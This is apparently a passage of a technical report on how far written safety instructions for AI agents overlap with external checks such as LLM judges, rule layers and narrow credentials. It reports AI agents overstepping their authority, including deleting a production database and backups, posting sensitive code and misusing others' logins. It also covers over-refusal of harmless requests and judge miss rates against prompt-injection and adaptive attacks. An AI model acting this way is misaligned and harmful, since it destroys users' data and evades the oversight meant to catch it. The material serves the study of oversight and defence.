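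| Railway's disaster backups | A separate site | They survived |

The token bypassed the separation between the two environments, and the backups were lost with the data because they were on the same volume. Crane's most recent other copy was three months old, and for a day and a half his customers rebuilt their bookings from payment records and emails. Railway then restored the data from the offsite copies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had been in touch with Crane. The offsite copies were the only protection that worked, and they shared neither the credential nor the storage location with the others.

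Two written instructions in the same prompt are nearly a single safeguard, because whatever leads the model to disregard one will probably lead it to disregard the other. Crane writes that Cursor's rules and his own project's rules failed simultaneously, which is to be expected because both were text in the same prompt.

The instructions failed for a reason unrelated to the token. If the agent's explanation is right, it assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, the same honest mistake as in the running example. The rule it quoted was also about destructive *git* commands, which change the history of a project's code, and deleting a storage volume isn't one of those. The PocketOS case is therefore weaker evidence that models ignore clear prohibitions than it first appears. It doesn't support the second half of premise 3, because the instruction and the external protections failed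 for different reasons, but it does count against the first half. Crane believed several external protections were in place, and all but one were useless once the agent picked up the token.

### What Claude Code's judge does not receive

A developer can also design an external check to avoid failing for the same reason as the model. The best-documented attempt is the LLM judge in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic withholds from the judge both the agent's own explanations and the results of its tools, meaning the contents of web pages and files and the output of commands. Planted instructions arrive in these results, and a page containing them could take over both the agent and the judge if both read it.

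The judge doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the judge can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. However, adding the messages and results made the judge worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest of these, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

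At launch, the judge's fast first filter and its two stages together had these error rates.

| Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions, share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| 10,000 ordinary actions, share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The two stages are not two layers of protection, because an action runs if *either* stage clears it. The second stage therefore greatly reduces false alarms but increases misses. Both stages also receive the same input, apart from a final instruction.

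In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not authorized it to overwrite the project's history. Both the agent and the judge see that request, so both could interpret it too broadly, and withholding tool results can't prevent this.

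The agent's words can also reach the judge when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so everything the second agent does looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has the judge review the handover itself, while the judge can still tell that it was the agent's idea. The judge never sees some actions, including edits to files inside the project. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above Anthropic's 17% and attributes it in particular to unmonitored file edits.

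Later changes suggest a way to give the judge more information while keeping it separate from the agent. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the judge with synthetic examples, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. When the harness looks up such facts directly, they don't pass through the agent, so a confused or hijacked agent has less chance to distort them.

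Some causes of failure affect people but not the judge. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The judge's rate did not change with session length.

### Shared causes in an agent's stack

These cases, together with the overlaps between language models, suggest five places to look.

| Shared cause | How one fault reaches several safeguards | Remedy |
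|---|---|---|
| Base model | The agent and the judge run on the same model, so one flaw in its training affects both | Put at least one limit in the stack that uses no language model |
| Policy text | The instruction, the rules and the judge's criteria all come from one document, and a harm missing from it is missing everywhere | Have someone else write the enforced limits, starting from a list of what could be lost |
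| Context | A planted instruction or a false statement reaches both the agent and the judge | Give the judge a separate, smaller input, and have the harness look up facts directly |
| Credentials | One token can delete the data, erase the backups and change the settings of the check | Use narrow, short-lived tokens, and keep backups under an account the agent can't reach |
| Operator's assumptions | A belief such as "the network is sealed" shapes the prompt and justifies switching other safeguards off | Test the belief from inside the environment before each run |

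Narrower credentials and separate backups remove the coupling almost completely, and a company can verify both in an afternoon. Using a different model for the judge keeps one model update from changing several safeguards at once, but it helps less overall because models from different vendors make many of the same mistakes. If two people write the policy text separately, they may contradict each other, and a check then blocks the agent for doing what its instruction permits.

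The operator's assumptions are the hardest to deal with because people don't list what they take for granted. Anthropic names careful validation of every internet connection and live log monitoring among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. Neither requires anyone to suspect that particular fault. A script of a few lines can try to reach an outside address and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

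### When people switch the check off

An external check can also be missing because someone switched it off. Before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. If a quarter of sessions have no check, the first half of premise 3 is false. At that rate, about 250 of the 1,000 harmful proposals in the earlier example would meet no check. Switching off the check leaves the prompt unchanged, so the instruction would prevent about 200 accidents instead of 14.

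Some evidence suggests that in-model safeguards keep working when the checks are bypassed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the checks bypassed, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when the model had full access and about 6% when OpenAI's own LLM judge was in place.

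For the Claude models, nearly all the protection against these attacks came from inside the model, but that result mostly reflects training rather than written instructions. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have made them easier for the newer ones to resist. Resisting an attacker also doesn't show that a model will avoid honest mistakes. GPT-5.6 deleted users' files mostly in sessions where the sandbox and the judge were off, so whatever safeguards the model had inside it were not enough to prevent those deletions.

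A developer can make the first half of premise 3 true by designing the agent to stop whenever its check stops working. The IEC draft relies on a similar approach. When a cooling fan breaks, the channels of a control system warm up at different rates and fail at different times, so a test that detects the first failure can shut the plant down before the second. The draft gives credit for such tests only if they reliably lead to a safe state. Similarly, the agent's harness could send the judge a command every few minutes that the judge should block, and pause all work if the judge approves it or does not reply.

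This does not address users who turn the check off on purpose. If a developer ships an agent with a bypass mode, premise 3 is false for every session that uses it, and the decision about the instruction has to account for those sessions.

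## How much safeguards overlap when measured together

When a user switches off the check, the risk depends on how often the agent oversteps by itself. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why some code won't compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent fixes the code but also posts a reply containing sensitive code on the forum from the user's account. The researchers ran four models on every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs.

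The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was 10.5% for the best combination of model and harness and 26.6% for the worst, and extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. The researchers deliberately left every unauthorized action possible, so these rates describe agents with no external check. Every task also contained some pressure to overstep, so the rates don't predict how often agents would do so in ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026) reports a rate of 19.5% for coding agents, also in scenarios designed to provoke the behavior.

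On matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when the pressure came from a planted malicious text (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often than the rest (14.0% against 21.6%). This suggests that instructing agents to ask first might help, but Zhang and colleagues did not tell some agents to ask and others not to, so the agents that asked may have been more careful anyway. Measuring redundancy requires four conditions, and their study covers only the one with neither safeguard. Testing premise 2, that the instruction would fail on whatever the check misses, requires the other three as well.

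### A statement of scope

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder in which an old-looking file holds the only copy of the production passwords. Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, identical except for a block of prompt text stating what the user had consented to. The table shows how often agents overstepped in Claude Code with its permission gate disabled.

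| Model | With the statement of scope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

In a set of 76 scenarios, a few lines of text prevented at least three quarters of the overstepping. The effect was much weaker in a larger set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the number of distractions. An explicit statement of scope lowered the rate of overstepping in the larger set by only about 3 percentage points for the two models with separately reported results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers treat the result from the 76 scenarios as an upper bound.

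In the larger set, the rate of overstepping also differed between products. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asks before continuing, while Claude Code and two others go ahead by default. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. OpenHands also completed more tasks across the three models that all the products ran, at 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code.

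These 500 scenarios come close to the four-condition experiment because both the text and the product varied, but they provide little evidence about premise 2. The statement of scope made no detectable difference in either OpenHands or Claude Code, so there was hardly any benefit for OpenHands to duplicate. With MiniMax-M2.7, OpenHands overstepped in only 1 of 485 completed runs, so the text had almost nothing to prevent. The products also differ in their prompts and tools, and if OpenHands asks partly because of its prompt, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of external checks.

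### Instructions against a guardrail

Naik and colleagues tested safety instructions and an external guardrail on the same 580 scenarios, which involve email, calendars, customer service and similar office work. Their guardrail is an LLM judge that checks each proposed tool call for missing details, skipped steps and irrelevant requests. The agent gets two retries to correct a faulty call before the guardrail blocks it. These are the changes in each model's overall score, in points out of 100, compared with no added defense.

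| Model | Safety instructions | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The guardrail also beat the instructions with Qwen3-Max and GPT-OSS-120B, and its gains for all six models lay between 2.8 and 7.7 points.

No fourth condition tested the instructions and the guardrail together, and this gap matters most for DeepSeek. Using both would add 7.7 points if the guardrail would have corrected every failure that the instructions corrected, and 13.2 points if the two corrected entirely different failures.

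The guardrail's lead should be interpreted cautiously for two reasons. First, the score measures correct use of tools, so an agent loses points for leaving out a harmless lookup. Second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the scenarios, ran the guardrail and graded the results, so the guardrail may partly have steered agents toward answers that the same model would later approve.

### One rule layer and four judges

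Yang measured overlap in the most detail, but without running an agent. The experiment used 1,119 agent actions written in advance, 560 of them labeled "block". Four LLM judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models) and a rule layer of 174 text patterns each gave a verdict on every action. A safeguard could allow, warn, block or answer "review", which refers the action to a person. Yang therefore scored everything twice, once counting referrals as catches (the *lenient count* here) and once counting them as misses (the *strict count*).

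On the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions (10.5%). If their misses were unrelated, about 6 actions (1.1%) would get past both, but 29 (5.2%) did. The rule layer missed 13.4% by itself, but only 7 actions (1.3%) got past both it and Opus, very close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

Premise 2 concerns what happens after one safeguard has failed. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rule layer caught 52, Haiku caught 30 and Sonnet caught 10. A premise like this one would be badly wrong for the rule layer, wrong about half the time for Haiku, and largely right for Sonnet, which missed more actions than any other judge.

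An instruction works through a language model, as an LLM judge does. Its overlap with an LLM judge is therefore probably more like the overlap between two judges, and its overlap with a rule layer more like the overlap between a judge and a rule layer. This is only an analogy, because Yang's experiment measured external checks against each other and none of its conditions included an instruction.

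### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts each joint miss rate into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of layers with unrelated misses that would together let through the same share of harmful actions.

1. Find the typical miss rate g of the safeguards in the stack, using the geometric mean. For two safeguards, g is the square root of p1 × p2.
2. If n layers each missed a share g and their misses were unrelated, all of them would miss a share gⁿ.
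3. Set gⁿ equal to the joint miss rate that the experiment found, and solve for n:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052. The natural logarithms of these values are −2.25 and −2.96, so n is 2.96 ÷ 2.25, or about 1.32. Using both judges is therefore equivalent to using about one and a third independent judges. For the rule layer and Opus, n is 2.06.

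A value of n above 1 does not always mean the second safeguard helps. In the earlier example, where the instruction misses 30% of cases and the check misses 5%, n is 1.43 even when the instruction adds nothing. Readers therefore need to compare n with the lowest value possible for the two miss rates, which Yang reports each time. The lowest value is 1 when the two safeguards are equally accurate.

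| Stack (strict count) | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Harmful actions missed by all, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 27 to 53 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rule layer and any one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 7 to 14 |

In the last two rows, a list of text patterns combined with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions than four judges did together. Using judges from different companies also barely helped. A DeepSeek judge, which Yang tested on two of the three sets of actions, overlapped with the other four about as much as the Claude judges overlapped with each other.

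These overlaps changed less than the underlying miss rates. When Yang collected the Claude verdicts again using fixed model versions, including an older Sonnet, Sonnet's misses on the lenient count fell from 95 to 21, while Opus's rose from 59 to 72. On the strict count, pairs of judges were still equivalent to 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rule layer with one judge to 1.88 to 2.18.

### Why accuracy did not predict added value

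Yang measured what each safeguard contributes by adding it to each of the four possible stacks of three judges drawn from a set of four. The table gives the number of extra harmful actions each safeguard stopped on the strict count, summed over the four stacks, so the same action can be counted more than once.

| Safeguard added | Its own miss rate | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
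| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with cloud-computing rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| Crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The remaining judge and the rule layer were about equally accurate, but the rule layer stopped four times as many of the harmful actions that the other safeguards missed. This is possible because accuracy depends on all 560 harmful actions, most of which any decent judge catches. A safeguard adds protection only by stopping the actions that the rest of the stack misses, which numbered between 19 and 32 here.

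This is also why the cloud-computing rules added nothing when several judges were already used together. On the set of cloud actions, the rules caught 15 that the original rules had missed, but all four judges also caught those 15.

Fixed rules don't always complement language models this well. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which describes a system of guardrails for teams of agents, reports that attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with no guardrail and 26.4% with fixed system-wide checks alone. A guard around each individual agent lowered the rate to 7.8%, and further checks that interpret the meaning of what agents do brought it down to 5.1%. The fixed checks there may have worked quite differently from the judges, but a difference in method is no use if the method rarely recognizes the harm. (This comparison, too, was between external layers, with no safety instruction to add or remove.)

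### The rule layer on unfamiliar actions

Yang's rule layer had an advantage on two of the three sets of actions, because its developers had tuned the rules on one and added rules after seeing which actions in the second got through. It missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these sets. In the third set, which covers cloud accounts, software delivery, databases and other areas the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87 (52.9%).

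At that rate, the rule layer lets through about half of the actions a judge misses, even if the rules' misses are unrelated to the judge's. Few actions got past both on the third set because the judges did well there. But a developer who read only the pooled result would expect the rules to catch nearly nine in ten of a judge's misses, when they might catch only five in ten on unfamiliar work.

The near-independence of the safeguards' misses may not carry over to other material. On 558 risky command-line snippets from another research team, the rule layer missed 431 and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and a judge's was about halfway between complete overlap and what unrelated misses would produce. Much of this seems to be because almost every snippet was hard for every safeguard.

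### Whether a referral counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, and no other safeguard did so for more than 17. The choice between the lenient and the strict count therefore affected GPT-5.5 most. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with that choice.

| Result | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4%, by far the best | 9.8%, ordinary |
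| φ between GPT-5.5 and the Claude judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules with a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 stops after all three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
| Layers that GPT-5.5 and one Claude judge are worth | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang calls all five results reversals, although the last two only shrink. Still, the lenient count made GPT-5.5 look better every time. A judge could score even better by referring every harmful action to a person, but it would stop none of them if nobody was there to answer.

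The right count depends on how often the reviewer stops dangerous commands. A reviewer no better than the paid testers in Anthropic's study, who stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, would stop about 6 of the 47 referrals. GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 8.7%, much nearer the strict figure than the lenient one. If a careful reviewer stopped 90% of the referrals, the miss rate would be 2.3%. A developer who measures an instruction to ask before acting faces the same choice about how to count, since a question prevents harm only if somebody gives the right answer.

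### Why Yang did not claim independence

The misses of the rule layer and the judges were almost uncorrelated (median φ of 0.01 on the strict count), but Yang tested the claim that the rule layer and the judges fail independently and withdrew it.

The test uses an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. The ratio is 1 if the misses are unrelated. To pass, the full range of ratios compatible with the data had to fall between 0.5 and 2, limits Yang set before the test. None of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge passed. The rule layer and GPT-5.5 shared only two misses on the lenient count, and the data were compatible with any ratio from 0.31 to 10, so those two safeguards could overlap heavily or hardly at all. For three of the four pairs, 560 actions were too few to pass the test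 even if the misses had been unrelated.

All four pairs passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.30. But GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed it, even though their odds ratio was 8.5, so Yang rejected the test as useless. The experiment detected no overlap between the rules and the judges on actions that nobody had adapted to get past them. The rule layer caught most of what each judge missed, which is enough to reject premise 2 for rules and judges but not to justify multiplying their miss rates.

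### A safety prompt among seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around two open chat models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and the more cautious Llama-2-7b, and tested them with 100 kinds of harmful request. One safeguard was a written safety instruction. The others were two filters for odd-looking text, a *guard model* that classifies requests and replies, two detectors that monitor the chat model's internal activity, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and takes the majority verdict.

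They argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **Shared vulnerability** is whether the same kinds of harmful request can get past both safeguards when an attacker adapts to each one separately.
- **Shared failure** is whether both safeguards let through the same piece of text. The formula for the joint miss rate is about this quantity.
- **Stack failure** is how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together, which is what matters to the people who rely on them.

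On Vicuna, most of the apparent overlap between safeguards arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, pairs of safeguards had a φ between 0.49 and 0.65, but two separate runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a φ of 0.62. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average φ by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama-2, the reduction was only 34%. Yang's figure for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method, so there seems to be no standard share of correlation that developers can attribute to difficulty.

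Shared failure found that φ can make two safeguards look completely redundant when neither is blocking anything. Two safeguards had a φ of exactly 1 on 800 shared prompts because both passed on whatever the unprotected model replied. Alotaibi and Ahmed sensibly recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

On Vicuna, attackers got through the combined stack of six safeguards, which excluded the guard model, 57% of the time. A count of the requests that beat every safeguard when each was tested alone predicted 47%. On Llama-2, the actual rate was 6.3% and the predicted rate was 1.3%. With the guard model included, too few attacks succeeded to check the prediction.

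### What the safety prompt added

How useful the prompt was on Vicuna depended on the attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Kind of attempt | No safeguard | Safety prompt only | Guard model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| One fixed attack, reused for every request | 32% | 13% | 0% |
| Attack adapted to the safeguard | 74% | 75% | 3% |
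| A different adaptive attack, with far fewer tries | 22% | 7% | 19% |

The first three rows favor keeping the guard model and deleting the prompt, but in the last row the guard model hardly helps, while the prompt prevents about two thirds of the successful attacks. Premise 2 denies that the prompt stops attacks that get past the guard model. These results don't show whether it does, because the researchers never tested the two as a pair, or the full stack with only the prompt removed.

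On Llama-2, against the first of the two adaptive attacks, the prompt alone cut successful attacks from 14.7% to 5.3%. The stack of six safeguards, which included the prompt, let through 6.3%. The other five therefore added no measurable protection beyond the written instruction, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for removing instructions. Because these external checks were weak, the result is not good evidence for a developer who has a strong one.

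The Vicuna results include all four conditions for one pair of safeguards, the safety prompt and a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The first adaptive attack succeeded 74% of the time with neither safeguard, 75% with only the prompt, 73% with only the detector and 76% with both. This is the design premise 2 requires, but neither safeguard worked against this attack, so there was no protection that could overlap. The models were also answering single requests and had no tools.

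### Harmless requests refused by the whole stack

Overlap is useful when safeguards mistakenly refuse harmless requests. A request gets an answer only if every safeguard allows it, so if two safeguards refuse the same harmless requests, using both blocks no more of them than using one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put 100 harmless requests to Vicuna, chosen to resemble the harmful ones. The model alone refused 8% of them, and with the safety prompt it refused 39%, more than with any other single safeguard. At least one of the seven safeguards refused 60% when the researchers tested them separately. If the refusals had been unrelated, that figure would have been 81%, so the safeguards did tend to refuse the same requests. (Some of this is automatic, since the 8 requests that the model refuses by itself count against every safeguard.)

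The natural prediction is therefore that the combined safeguards would refuse 60% of the requests. They refused 83%, including 23 requests that no safeguard had refused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the prediction was 90%, and the combined safeguards refused all but two. The researchers attribute the extra refusals to an interaction between the safety prompt and the voting method, which both change how the model replies and together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

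This complicates premise 6, that the instruction has drawbacks. A developer who tests a safety instruction by itself may underestimate its drawbacks when it is combined with other safeguards. The size of the error is unknown even here, because nobody measured how many of the 83 refusals would have disappeared if only the prompt had been removed.

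## Safeguards that look unnecessary until conditions change

Even if somebody removed only the safety prompt from a stack like this one, repeated every test, and found no extra harm, the result could not support premise 4 of the argument for removing the prompt, which is that conditions stay as they were when the developer tested the stack. Every run would use the same model, tools, permissions and kinds of task, so the tests would not show what happens when any of these change.

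### Masking and margin

*Masking* occurs when a working safeguard hides the fact that another is missing or faulty. In the running example, suppose the agent's login can only read the production database. A developer deletes the instruction "never delete production data", runs 1,000 tasks, and finds all the production data still there. The read-only login would have protected the data whether the instruction was excellent or useless. The test therefore shows how the whole stack performed that day, but it can't show how good the instruction was.

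*Margin* is the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would leave a system unprotected. If the instruction and the read-only login would each be enough alone, the margin is 2. Deleting the instruction lowers it to 1, and a single stray credential can then expose the database. As long as the login holds, there are no accidents with or without the instruction, so counting accidents doesn't reveal the lower margin, and the instruction looks unnecessary even though it is a working backup.

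### Blown fuses on the Therac-20

The best-known case of masking comes from radiotherapy. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the Therac-25, a machine that treated tumors with electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

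The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented the machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL relied more on software for these functions in the Therac-25 and decided not to keep all the protective hardware. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

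Some of the software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, came from the Therac-20 and contained a fault. If an operator entered "x" for X-ray and quickly corrected it to "e" for electron, the software could set part of the machine for the old entry and part for the new one. It apparently never checked whether the two matched. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, made this correction for a patient due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggest that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months later. Three weeks after his treatment, the same sequence of keys gave another patient at the clinic a fatal overdose. The clinic had treated more than 500 people with the machine over two years before the first of these accidents.

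The Therac-20 at the University of Chicago had the same fault, but its protective circuits kept the beam off each time, so it only blew fuses. Fuses and breakers might trip three times a week when a new class of students started using the machine, then give no trouble for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the center's physicist, Frank Borger, experimented and traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription.

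An engineer who had disconnected the Therac-20's protective circuits during a quiet month would probably have seen no overdose and might have concluded that the circuits were unnecessary. The software's good record on that machine depended on the circuits as well as the software. Leveson and Turner write that safety is a quality of the system in which software is used, not of the software itself. They also blame poor engineering practice and the manufacturer's slow response, so the missing interlocks only partly explain the Therac-25 overdoses. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, it added hardware safeguards against software errors, among other changes.

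AECL removed outer protections and relied on the inner one, the reverse of what is being argued for here. Either kind of protection can hide a fault in the other, however. If an instruction stops an agent from ever trying to delete production data, a flaw in the external check can go unnoticed, as the Therac-20's software fault did.

The blown fuses were a warning that the circuits were regularly preventing something. *Wrapping Up Reliability*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Saltzer and Kaashoek, recommends that any layer that masks a fault also report it, so people can tell how much tolerance for failure is left. In an agent's stack, the equivalent is a log of blocked commands that somebody reads.

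### Four written safeguards in sixteen combinations

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) measured masking in agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, to find out which safeguards would disappear in the process. In such a system, an *acceptance gate* runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new version if it does better.

The experiments used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards. In AppWorld, the agent's notes contain logins for several apps, and in the harm tasks the login for the app it needs belongs to somebody else. In OpsSim, the agent removes stale entries from a computer system, and its notes suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use.

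| Environment | Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | AUTH | Labels each note with its owner's name |
| AppWorld | VERIFY | Tells the agent to look up the user's own login and use a noted one only if it matches |
| AppWorld | PROFILE | Tells the agent to check after logging in that the account is the user's |
| AppWorld | CAUTION | Tells the agent to use only the user's own logins |
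| OpsSim | SCOPE | Limits the agent to entries within the request |
| OpsSim | CONFIRM | Tells the agent to ask the owner before deleting |
| OpsSim | LEASTPRIV | Allows administrator rights only after a permission error, and only for a specific entry |
| OpsSim | DRYRUN | Requires a rehearsal before deleting everything that matches a pattern |

So et al. measured the harm rate for all 16 combinations of four safeguards being present or absent. These are some of the AppWorld results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model, and Qwen3-30B, a much weaker one.

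| Safeguards in place | Logins misused, DeepSeek | Logins misused, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| All except AUTH | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| AUTH only | 0% | 13.3% |
| VERIFY only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| CAUTION only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| PROFILE only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

The researchers call a combination protected if its harm rate is at most 5%. They define margin as the smallest number of deletions that leads to an unprotected combination. With DeepSeek, either AUTH or VERIFY is enough alone, so somebody has to delete both to expose the harm, and the margin of the full set is 2. With Qwen3-30B, deleting AUTH is enough, so the margin of the same text is 1. (PROFILE looks weak with DeepSeek partly because the audit counted the account check that PROFILE itself requires as misuse. Without that quirk, DeepSeek's margin would be 3.)

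### Why a test rarely notices

So and colleagues then ran 411 improvement loops under ten different gate rules. In 393 of them, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each round, usually for eight rounds, and the gate accepted or rejected each deletion. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

A typical batch had 40 tasks, of which about four offered an opportunity for harm. When a deletion in AppWorld left DeepSeek with an adequate set of safeguards, new harm appeared in only 1.6% of harm tasks. When it did not, the figure was 42.2%. The chance that four harm tasks reveal a masked deletion is therefore:

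1 − (1 − 0.016)⁴ ≈ 6%

Adding more harm tasks is of limited help, because the remaining safeguards keep the new harm small. A gate would need about 200 harm tasks to detect an increase of 0.8 percentage points four times out of five. Even then, it would measure only a slight rise in present harm and not the deletion's main effect, which is the loss of protection against a later failure.

The next table compares five gate rules in AppWorld, with six loops per rule. All loops used DeepSeek, and the researchers later ran the final prompts with Qwen3-30B. The original prompt had a margin of 2.

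| The gate accepts a deletion if | Loops that became unprotected | Average final margin | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| It solves more, and the batch's harm tasks show no new harm | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| It solves more, and passes a separate audit of 120 harm runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| It solves more, and stays protected when each remaining safeguard is removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
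| The improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120-run audit kept every loop protected with DeepSeek, but five of its six final prompts had a margin of only 1. The audit failed to preserve safeguards only where others could block the same harm. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one safeguard blocked each kind of harm, it rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest gate had accepted.

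### Why a larger batch can delete more

The significance test did best in AppWorld because the safeguards there barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Deleting one rarely produced a convincing improvement, so the gate accepted only 4% of proposed deletions under this test, compared with 48% under the simplest rule. Where a safeguard does reduce the number of completed tasks, the same test can reliably identify it as a burden.

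In OpsSim, the owner sometimes fails to answer a CONFIRM request, at a rate the researchers can adjust, and the agent then can't finish the task. The test compares tasks that only the new prompt solves with tasks that only the old one solves. If all of these tasks favor the new prompt, the gate needs at least five of them. If the two prompts were equally good, all five tasks would favor the new one by chance 3% of the time. With four tasks, this would happen 6% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. If a safeguard makes the agent fail 15% of tasks, removing it produces about three tasks that only the new prompt solves in a batch of 20, and about six in a batch of 40.

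At that rate of task loss, all six loops with 20-task batches stayed protected, and all six with 40-task batches lost their protection. When only about 3% of tasks were lost to CONFIRM, five of six loops with 120-task batches still lost protection, while none with 40-task batches did. The 120-task result is less certain because those batches included many repeats from a pool of 60 tasks. Before running these loops, So and colleagues had predicted where protection would begin to fail for each batch size.

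A larger batch measures a safeguard's drawbacks more precisely, but the other safeguards still mask its benefit. The same imbalance arises when a company compares two prompts on thousands of ordinary tasks and a few dozen dangerous ones. Collecting more data this way can make the company more confident in deleting an instruction because it is slightly inconvenient.

### The harness that passed its audit

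One AppWorld loop used the gate that rejects a deletion if any harm task in the batch shows new harm. It went as follows:

1. The gate accepted the deletion of PROFILE. AUTH, VERIFY and CAUTION remained, and the margin was still 2.
2. It accepted the deletion of AUTH. The margin fell to 1, because losing VERIFY would now leave only CAUTION, which lets DeepSeek misuse logins in 16.7% of harm tasks.
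3. It accepted the deletion of CAUTION, leaving VERIFY alone.
4. In each of the five remaining rounds, the program proposed deleting VERIFY, and the gate refused.

With DeepSeek, the final harness misused a login in 2.5% of runs (1 of 40), within the 5% limit. With Qwen3-30B, it misused a login in 57.5% of runs (23 of 40). The original harness misused no logins with either model. The three deletions had raised DeepSeek's success on ordinary tasks only from 40% to 42.5%.

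The jump occurred because the gate had kept VERIFY, the one safeguard DeepSeek needed, and deleted the one Qwen3-30B mainly relied on. In the earlier measurements, VERIFY alone was nearly perfect for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 60% of harm tasks both with VERIFY alone and with no safeguards. Changing the model can weaken every written safeguard at once, which makes it a shared cause of the kind the beta factor describes.

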